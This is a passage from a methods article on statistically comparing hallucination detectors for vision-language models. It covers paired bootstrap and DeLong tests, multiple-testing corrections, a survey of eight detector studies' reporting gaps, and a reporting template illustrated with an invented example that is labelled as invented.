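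The test assumes that items are independent, but words from the same caption are not. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that the test also assumes fixed models and a test sample independent of their training data. For a trained detector such as BICR, the test can therefore show that one trained copy beats another detector, but not that a copy trained with a new seed would also beat it.

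Cross-validation violates the assumption more seriously. It trains a detector several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data for testing, so every item serves for both training and testing. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, simulated pairs of models with equal expected performance, where a test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of cases. On one dataset, the DeLong test found a difference in 21% of cases with ten-fold cross-validation, and in 77% when they repeated it 30 times, because the test treats each repeat as new evidence even though it reuses the same data.

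### The paired bootstrap

To compare two detectors, one bootstraps the images as for a single AUROC, but computes both AUROCs on each redrawn set and keeps their difference. The standard deviation (SD) of these differences is the SE of the gap, and the middle 95% of them form its interval. Redrawing the images separately for each detector would ignore the covariance between their AUROCs.

In their paper on *pROC*, a software package for these comparisons, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) found that the bootstrap and the DeLong test agree closely and that the DeLong test runs much faster. For captions, a bootstrap that redraws whole images is the better choice because it keeps related words together. The bootstrap also works for metrics other than AUROC. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), for example, uses the DeLong test for AUROC and a paired bootstrap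 for AUPR and F1.

Robin and colleagues' medical example shows how much the covariance can matter. They compared the AUROC of a neurological score for 141 patients with the AUROCs of smoothed versions of the same ROC curve. One smoothed version differed from the original by 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.0000006, while another differed by 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.3. There is therefore no fixed number of points above which a gap is statistically significant.

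### Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie

Suppose detector A scores 80% and B scores 77%, each with a 95% interval of ±2 points. The three-point gap is significant even though the intervals (78% to 82% and 75% to 79%) overlap. Each score has a standard error of 1.02 points, so the difference has a standard error of 1.44 points if there is no covariance, and the gap is 2.1 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.7 between the scores, the gap is 3.8 standard errors.

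*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives another example in which two confidence intervals overlap but the difference has a p-value of 0.03. It also explains that intervals that don't overlap do imply a significant difference under the same assumptions. In the simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to a 5% significance test. That rule is for independent samples, and two detectors that score the same items can differ significantly even when their 84% intervals overlap, so one should report an interval for the difference.

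### A change of order is a difference of differences

Whether the order has changed depends on four AUROCs. Writing $P$ for photographs and $S$ for synthetic scenes, the change in the gap is

$$\Delta = (A_P - B_P) - (A_S - B_S)$$

The two benchmarks have no items in common, so nothing can be paired across them and the variances add:

$$\text{SE}(\Delta)^2 = \text{SE}(A_P - B_P)^2 + \text{SE}(A_S - B_S)^2$$

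Within each benchmark, the detectors should still be compared on the same items.

A significant gap on one benchmark and a nonsignificant gap on the other don't establish that the gap changed. Suppose A leads B by three points on both, with an SE of 1 on photographs and 2 on rendered scenes. The p-values are 0.003 and 0.13, yet the change in the gap is zero. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* uses these numbers in an example about two medical trials. It is especially easy to infer a change wrongly with CLEVR, where accurate models make so few errors that even a large gap may not be significant.

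A reversal requires a gap clearly above zero on one benchmark and clearly below zero on the other, in which case $\Delta$ is also clearly different from zero. A large $\Delta$ alone isn't enough, because the lead may only have shrunk.

A reversal is also easier to interpret than a narrower lead. AUROC has no common scale across benchmarks, so a nine-point lead on one can shrink on another simply because every detector there scores close to chance or close to 100%. A difference in scale can change the size of a lead, but not which detector is ahead.

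### Three cases from the InsLen results

Lai and colleagues report means and SDs over three runs, but not the scores of the single runs, so nobody else can pair them. The calculations below treat the runs of the two detectors as independent. If the detectors' scores rise and fall together, the true SEs are smaller. For SVAR and GLSim on MSCOCO with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the SDs are 1.69 and 2.14, and the SE of the gap is

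$$\sqrt{\frac{1.69^2 + 2.14^2}{3}} = 1.57$$

The intervals again need a multiplier from the t distribution. With two independent sets of three runs and equal true SDs, the gap has four degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.78. If one detector varies much more than the other, the degrees of freedom can drop to two, and the multiplier rises to 4.30. The table uses both, in points of AUROC. (For the change in the gap, which draws on four sets of runs, both are somewhat cautious.)

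| Comparison | Estimate | SE | 95% interval, multiplier 2.78 | 95% interval, multiplier 4.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVAR − GLSim, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5** | | | | |
| MSCOCO | +5.05 | 1.57 | 0.7 to 9.4 | −1.7 to 11.8 |
| CLEVR | −19.03 | 2.23 | −25.2 to −12.9 | −28.6 to −9.5 |
| Change | 24.08 | 2.73 | 16.5 to 31.6 | 12.4 to 35.8 |
| **SVAR − entropy, Qwen3-VL** | | | | |
| MSCOCO | +9.13 | 1.27 | 5.6 to 12.7 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
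| CLEVR | +0.34 | 1.46 | −3.7 to 4.4 | −5.9 to 6.6 |
| Change | 8.79 | 1.93 | 3.4 to 14.2 | 0.5 to 17.1 |
| **InsLen − SVAR, InstructBLIP** | | | | |
| MSCOCO | +7.91 | 1.39 | 4.1 to 11.8 | 1.9 to 13.9 |
| CLEVR | −0.77 | 0.78 | −2.9 to 1.4 | −4.1 to 2.6 |
| Change | 8.68 | 1.59 | 4.3 to 13.1 | 1.8 to 15.5 |

The order of SVAR and GLSim probably reverses between photographs and CLEVR in this experiment. The gap between them certainly changed, and GLSim is clearly ahead on CLEVR. SVAR's lead on photographs is less certain, because its interval includes zero with the larger multiplier. Run-by-run scores might resolve this. If the two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.7 across runs, the interval would be 1.2 to 8.9 points even with the larger multiplier.

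On Qwen3-VL, SVAR's lead over entropy on photographs mostly disappears on CLEVR. Both the lead and its reduction are distinguishable from zero with either multiplier, though the reduction only barely so with the larger one. These results don't show that the two detectors are equally good on CLEVR, since either could be ahead by about four points.

InsLen and SVAR swap places on InstructBLIP, which Kendall's tau counts as a disagreement between the benchmarks. But SVAR leads by about one SE on CLEVR, so the data don't show which detector is better there. They show that InsLen's lead shrank, but not that the order reversed.

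### If the reported SDs are too small

The intervals depend on SDs that look too small for some of the CLEVR results. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, about 30 wrong answers per run would give each detector an SE of 5.3 or 5.4 points in a single run. If the three runs used separate questions, the SE of the mean gap would be 4.3 points instead of 2.2, and GLSim's lead would be 19 ± 8.5 points. The lead would be 19 ± 15 points if all three runs used the same questions. GLSim stays ahead on CLEVR in both cases, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

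Judging from the AUPRs of the detectors nearest chance, Qwen3-VL gives perhaps 100 wrong answers per run. The SE of the change between SVAR and entropy would then rise from 1.9 to about 2.7 points, but the 8.8-point change would still be more than three SEs. InstructBLIP gives plenty of both right and wrong answers. For each detector in a single run, the formula gives about 0.8 points, close to the reported SDs of 0.94 and 0.97, so the tie doesn't depend on doubtful SDs.

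Differences in set-up are a bigger problem than any of this. The reversal in the ranking of SVAR and GLSim disappeared in Wu and colleagues' later results, and an interval calculated from one paper's runs can't account for what changed between the two papers.

### Intervals for ranks

The bootstrap can show how certain each detector's rank is, which a table ordered by mean score does not. In each redraw, one computes every detector's AUROC on the same images and ranks the detectors. The middle 95% of a detector's ranks over 2,000 redraws form its rank interval. Reporting how often each detector came first is also useful. If detector A leads detector B by one SE of their difference, B comes out ahead in about 16% of the redraws.

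These percentages are not the probability that a detector is truly the best. The redraws centre on the observed scores, so they tend to reproduce the observed order. Two equally good detectors can therefore look well separated if the original sample happens to favour one of them.

Without item scores, pairwise comparisons can still give a rough rank interval. A detector's best possible rank is one more than the number of detectors significantly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of detectors minus the number significantly behind it. On CLEVR with LLaVA-1.5, the SDs from Lai and colleagues and the multiplier of 2.78 put InsLen first and Internal Confidence last. The other five detectors each have an interval from second to sixth place. GLSim's fall from second place on MSCOCO to fifth on CLEVR is therefore weak evidence that its rank changed, although its performance clearly fell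 to chance.

### Testing many pairs

Seven detectors form 21 pairs, so comparing every pair on each of five VLMs takes 105 tests. If no two detectors differed, about five of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Robin and colleagues' software does not correct for this, so users have to do it themselves.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.200, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so the first two pass. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses 0.017 for all three, so only the first would pass. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) makes a comparison of the same form, using the DeLong test to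 compare three training mixtures with one baseline on shared images and then applying Holm's procedure to the three p-values.

Three runs are a poor basis for such corrections. The first of 21 pairs has to reach a p-value of 0.0024, which takes a gap of about 3 SEs when the SE comes from thousands of items. When the SE comes from three runs, it takes 6.9 SEs with four degrees of freedom and more than 20 with two. Even GLSim's 19-point lead over SVAR on CLEVR is only 8.6 SEs, and the two detectors' SDs are so unequal that two degrees of freedom are more realistic than four. This is a strong reason to test on items rather than on three averages.

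Choosing a few comparisons in advance also helps. If researchers decide before the experiment to compare only SVAR and GLSim, they need no correction for the other 20 pairs. But a reader who picks that pair because its change stands out in a table has in effect looked at all 105, and the intervals above are not adjusted for that.

### The luck of the winner

Using the same items to choose the best detector and report its score makes that score too high on average. If seven detectors were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of one point, the top score would exceed the true value by about 1.35 points on average.

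Chance can also make the order seem to change between photographs and synthetic scenes. A detector that came first on photographs partly by chance will probably rank lower on the next benchmark, whether that benchmark contains rendered scenes or more photographs. To estimate how much of a drop is due to chance, one can pick the top detector on half of the photographs and see how far it falls when all the detectors are ranked on the other half.

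To avoid the bias from choosing and measuring an uncertainty score on the same items, Wang and colleagues chose the best score on one half of the items, measured it on the other half, swapped the halves, and averaged over 200 random splits. Choosing on all the items instead changed the reported AUROCs by at most two points. This bias is small, but many detectors differ by less than that.

Settings can introduce the same bias, because a new detector has an advantage if researchers tune only that detector on images like the test images. Lai and colleagues chose the number of image patches and the layer they come from separately for each VLM, but kept the original settings for the older detectors. InsLen's lead doesn't seem to depend on one setting, the relative weight of its two halves. On MSCOCO, it beat the best older detector on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL with weights anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

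### Averaging over benchmarks

Many papers end with a mean over all benchmarks, which can hide large differences between photographs and synthetic scenes. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, NLL has a slightly higher mean AUROC over MSCOCO and CLEVR than SVAR (64.1% versus 62.2%). NLL scores about 64% on both benchmarks, whereas SVAR scores 73% on MSCOCO and 51% on CLEVR. Someone who works with photographs would therefore lose almost nine points by choosing NLL.

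A mean rank works even though AUROCs from different benchmarks have no common scale, but, like Kendall's tau, it ignores the size of a lead. It also depends on which other detectors are included. SVAR ranks second and seventh on the two benchmarks, a mean of 4.5, and NLL ranks sixth and fourth, a mean of 5. Without GLSim and entropy, the means become 3.5 for SVAR and 3 for NLL, so NLL overtakes SVAR although neither detector's scores have changed.

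An average makes more sense when a detector has to work on a known mixture of images, and its weights should match that mixture. With Lai and colleagues' means for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, SVAR has a higher weighted AUROC than GLSim if photographs make up more than 79% of the images, and a lower one if they make up less. This break-even point is uncertain. It would be above 96% if SVAR's true lead on photographs were only 0.7 points, the lower end of the narrower interval.

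The weighted mean assumes that the user sets a separate threshold for each kind of image. If the user sets one threshold for all images, scores must also be comparable between photographs and rendered scenes. Suppose a detector separates hallucinated from correct statements perfectly within each kind, but rates every statement about a photograph as more suspicious than any statement about a rendered scene. Its mean AUROC is 100%. If each kind of image supplies half of the hallucinated statements and half of the correct ones, its AUROC on the combined set is 75%, because it ranks every hallucinated statement about a rendered scene below every correct statement about a photograph.

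Claiming that one detector is better across benchmarks in general requires a different test, which counts each benchmark as a single observation. *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) compares models on the same patients within each task and uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test across tasks. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in favour of one model outweigh the rest. With four benchmarks, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125, even if one detector wins on all four, and getting below 0.05 requires at least six. Counting five VLMs on four benchmarks as 20 observations would give a much smaller p-value, but those results are not independent because they share images and questions.

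The estimated change in the gap between two detectors can help us decide whether to average the gap across benchmarks. If the change is small and its interval is narrow, the gap is similar on both benchmarks, and combining them gives a more precise estimate of it. But for SVAR and GLSim on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the simple mean gives GLSim a seven-point lead, which is far from the result on either benchmark.

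## What studies report now and what a reader needs

All these checks need numbers that papers often leave out. To judge a claim that one detector beats another, a reader needs the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the number of hallucinations in the test. Eight detector studies from 2025 and 2026 show how often papers report these numbers. They include the InsLen study by Lai and colleagues, VLM-UQBench by Wang and colleagues, and HaloProbe by Zohrabi and colleagues.

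*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) tested detectors on object words in captions, including words that make no claim about the picture, such as "people" in "a bench for people to sit on". *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (Ren and Chandra, 2026) ranked answers to multiple-choice questions about videos by how likely they were to be wrong. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compared semantic entropy with two related scores on medical images.

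Two of the studies present new detectors. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely a word's attention spreads over different kinds of object in the picture. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trains small networks that, before a VLM writes anything, use its hidden states to predict whether its answer will contain a hallucination.

The table describes the main detection results in each paper.

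| Study | Benchmarks | Test items and errors | Runs | Spread and paired intervals | Simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | MSCOCO, Objects365, POPE, CLEVR | 5,000 images or questions per run on MSCOCO and CLEVR; no error count for CLEVR | three, with new images or questions | SD over runs, except on POPE | NLL, entropy |
| Wang and colleagues | VizWiz, CLEVR | 122 to about 150 items per VizWiz set; 462 CLEVR questions | one draw of ten answers; a second draw for four VLMs | 95% bootstrap intervals, images kept whole | answer length |
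| Hsu and colleagues | MSCOCO captions | 1,321 to 1,983 hallucinated and 1,878 to 1,975 real mentions per VLM, a third of them for testing | three, each with a new split by image | means only | word position |
| Ren and Chandra | HERBench, Perception Test | 963 and 911 questions; about 510 and 250 to 350 errors per model | one fixed split each, then 30 more | 95% paired intervals, videos kept whole | seven confidence and agreement scores |
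| Gautam and colleagues | VQA-RAD, KvasirVQA-x1 | 451 and 500 questions; no error count | one per setting | none; gaps of 1 to 2 points count as possible noise | none |
| Song and colleagues | MSCOCO captions | 1,000 images; no count of words or errors | one | none | output probability, entropy |
| Kogilathota and colleagues | six question benchmarks, pooled | 2,000 questions; about 120 to 310 errors per VLM | one split, one seed | none | none |
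| Zohrabi and colleagues | MSCOCO captions | 500 images | one value per detector | none; rivals' scores come from other images | none |

(The error counts for Ren and Chandra and for Kogilathota and colleagues follow from the accuracies and error rates they report.)

Five of the eight papers give neither a standard deviation nor an interval for the scores they compare. In one of the five, Gautam and colleagues still advise treating gaps of 1 to 2 points as possible noise, and they list confidence intervals and paired tests as future work. By their standard, 59 of the 96 comparisons between semantic entropy and VASE, a variant that also uses distorted images, have gaps small enough to be noise.

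Even that standard may be too lenient. With 451 questions, half of them answered wrongly, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points for an AUROC of 75%. A two-point gap would be significant only if the two scores' errors had a correlation of at least 0.9. Such a high correlation is possible because VASE and semantic entropy use the same answers to the undistorted image, but readers cannot check it from the table.

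On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Song and colleagues report an AUROC of 76.6% for their detector and 74.9% for the best rival. If their captions contained about three object words per image and 22% of those words were hallucinated, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 1.7-point gap would then be about one standard error of the difference if the two AUROC estimates were uncorrelated, and about two if their correlation were 0.7, so the gap may or may not reflect a real difference between the detectors.

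The comparison also lacks a position baseline. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, a detector that used only position reached 81% on this VLM. That figure isn't directly comparable with 76.6% because the captions and counting rules differ, but a position-only detector, which ignores the image, might have scored highest here too.

Kogilathota and colleagues report AUROCs to four decimal places, such as 0.9150 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That model made roughly 580 errors across the 10,000 questions, so about 116 fell in the test set. The SE of its AUROC is therefore about 1.8 points, which is too large for the third and fourth decimals to be meaningful. For questions about relations, the same model's error rate of 0.87% implies 15 errors in total and about three in the test set, too few to estimate a useful AUROC.

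Zohrabi and colleagues compare HaloProbe's AUROC of 93.50% with the 90.19% reported in a rival detector's paper. They argue that the numbers are directly comparable because both studies used random MSCOCO images. But GLSim's score on Qwen3-VL differed by 8.6 points between two laboratories that both used MSCOCO. Running the rival on HaloProbe's 500 images would have given a direct comparison.

Ren and Chandra give the fullest report. They use AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, rather than AUROC. AURC is the average of the error rates among the most trusted answer, the two most trusted, the three most trusted and so on, so lower is better. Before running the models on the test data, they wrote down their criteria for success: a mean reduction in AURC of at least 1%, a 95% interval above zero, and no model more than 1% worse. On Perception Test, the reduction was 18.87%, with an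 interval of 15.41% to 22.12% from 10,000 redraws of whole videos.

### A reporting template

The gaps in the table suggest seven things to report.

1. State what each run redraws and what stays fixed. Ren and Chandra later generated a second set of answers with a different prompt and different software, keeping the models and the test videos. The reduction fell from 18.87% to 15.67% on Perception Test and from 16.64% to 12.34% on HERBench. Both new values lie near the bottom of the original intervals, which covered only the choice of videos.

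2. Give the number of runs, the mean and the SD, and call the SD by its name, since "±" could also mean an SE. Hsu and colleagues split their images afresh three times and published only the averages, so a reader can't tell how much the scores moved between splits. Five runs would be a sensible minimum where new runs are affordable, because an SD from three is so uncertain.

3. Count the hallucinated and the correct items, and the images they come from. These counts determine how precise an AUROC can be. Ren and Chandra warn that their 963 HERBench questions concern only 34 videos, so the interval rests on far fewer independent units than the number of questions suggests.

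4. Give a paired interval for every gap the text claims. On HERBench, Ren and Chandra's method reduced AURC by 1.08 percentage points more than the best score that needs no training, with an interval from −0.70 to 2.91. The method had the better average, but the data don't show that it is better. Publishing every item's score and label lets readers compute the gaps that the authors left out.

5. Report each benchmark and question type separately. Averaged over eight VLMs, the best-placed probe of Kogilathota and colleagues has an AUROC of 87% on the pooled questions, but only 46% to 86% within the eight subject areas. A pooled score can exceed all its parts if a probe learns which subjects are hard. The VLMs were wrong on 21% of questions about knowledge and identity and on 7% of those about attributes.

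6. Include position and length as baselines. On LLaVA-1.5, Hsu and colleagues found that PAS beat entropy by nine points on all mentions. When they compared real and hallucinated words at matching positions, PAS trailed by 13 points. For the seven detectors without training that score individual words, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is about −0.2 (calculated from their AUROCs), although the photographs and the VLM are the same. On short answers, the number of words takes the place of position.

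7. Fix the settings and the main comparisons before testing, and say which data the settings came from. Gautam and colleagues tuned one method of grouping answers to maximise AUROC, in 20 trials, while the other method had nothing to tune. They say that they used a validation split for this, and they warn readers about the asymmetry.

### An example with invented numbers

The table gives invented results for two imaginary detectors, A and B, on one VLM. Each entry is the mean AUROC in per cent, with the SD over five runs in brackets.

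| Test set (invented) | Hallucinated and correct items per run | Detector A | Detector B | Position or length | A − B, with 95% paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph captions | 1,200 and 4,800 | 78.4 (0.9) | 74.9 (1.0) | 76.9 (0.9) | +3.5 (2.7 to 4.3) |
| CLEVR, colour questions | 150 and 850 | 61.2 (2.7) | 67.0 (2.4) | 50.0 (0.0) | −5.8 (−8.1 to −3.5) |
| CLEVR, counting questions | 250 and 750 | 60.3 (2.0) | 61.0 (2.2) | 50.0 (0.0) | −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.2) |

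A results paragraph to go with it might read:

> This example is invented. Each of the five runs sampled 2,000 photographs and 2,000 CLEVR scenes, with one question per scene, and no image appeared in more than one run. The VLM decoded greedily and used one prompt per task, so the SDs reflect the choice of images but not the wording of the prompt. Both detectors were tuned on 500 other photographs, and the plan listed the three comparisons of A with B before the first run. The intervals come from resampling whole images 2,000 times within each run. Detector A leads B by 3.5 points on photograph captions and trails it by 5.8 on colour questions, and both gaps remain significant after Holm's correction. The gap shifts by 9.3 points (6.9 to 11.7) between these two tasks. On counting questions, either detector could be ahead. On captions, A beats word position by 1.5 points (0.7 to 2.3), while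 B scores below it. Every CLEVR answer is one word long, so length is uninformative there.

From these numbers, a reader could conclude that, with this VLM and these prompts, A is better than B at finding invented objects in photograph captions, while B is better at finding wrong colour answers about CLEVR scenes.

These results would not support the claim that A is better for photographs and B for rendered scenes, because the task and the kind of error changed along with the images. They also would not show that A's lead on captions comes from using the image, because word position alone would beat B by two points there. The authors would still have to repeat the comparison at matching word positions.

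### Objections to asking for more

Extra runs can take a lot of compute. Gautam and colleagues needed 21 answers for every question in their main comparison: one baseline answer, ten for the original image and ten for distorted versions. With 951 questions, four prompts and three VLMs, that comes to about 240,000 answers, and five runs would take 1.2 million. Ren and Chandra report about 42 GPU seconds per question on Perception Test, or about 22 GPU hours for one pass through their 1,888 questions.

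This is a fair reason to do fewer complete reruns, but not to leave out intervals or error counts. A bootstrap needs no new answers, and retraining a small probe takes little compute. Kogilathota and colleagues extracted the hidden states of eight VLMs for 10,000 questions and trained all their probes in about ten GPU hours on a single consumer graphics card. Further training seeds could reuse the same hidden states. If generating new answers takes most of the compute, testing a second prompt on a few hundred items would at least show whether the ranking is fragile.

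A more serious worry is that a narrow interval makes a bad benchmark look trustworthy. Hsu and colleagues found that when a mention makes no claim about the picture, CHAIR still counts it as a hallucination about half the time. Such mentions make up 28% to 37% of the hallucinations CHAIR counts on four newer VLMs, compared with about 2% on LLaVA-1.5. More photographs would narrow the interval around the AUROC but would not correct this error.

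The error can also favour one detector over another. At a threshold that flags 10% of real objects, NLL flags 16% to 29% of the mentions without a claim, and SVAR flags 46% to 57%. SVAR flags almost every object that a caption says is absent, as in "no cars are visible". Whenever CHAIR labels such a phrase as a hallucination, the evaluation counts SVAR's false alarm as a correct detection.

Statistics can't correct systematic labeling errors, so someone has to read a sample of the labels. Hsu and colleagues had two people relabel 250 mentions, and they agreed with the automatic labels 91% of the time on whether a mention was real, hallucinated or without a claim. The results of such a check belong next to the intervals, and if it finds a systematic error, correcting the labels matters more than doing another five runs.

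Resampling also gives no information about kinds of images that the sample doesn't contain. Ren and Chandra learned this from an earlier version of their method, which used no labels from the new dataset to decide whether to replace a model's own confidence with a learned score. It reduced AURC by 10.95% on one video benchmark and by 19.81% on another. Resampling those two benchmarks could not have shown that on a third, with 3,200 questions, the average reduction would be 0.09% and one model's ranking would get worse.

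To fix this, they labelled some videos from the new dataset and used the learned score only if it clearly helped there. With 50 labelled videos from Perception Test, the learned score made the ranking worse in 20 of 90 trials without this check and in three with it. With 250 labelled videos, neither approach made the ranking worse. Someone choosing a detector for rendered scenes can likewise label a sample of those scenes and compare the candidates on it, even if the candidates' intervals on photographs are narrow.
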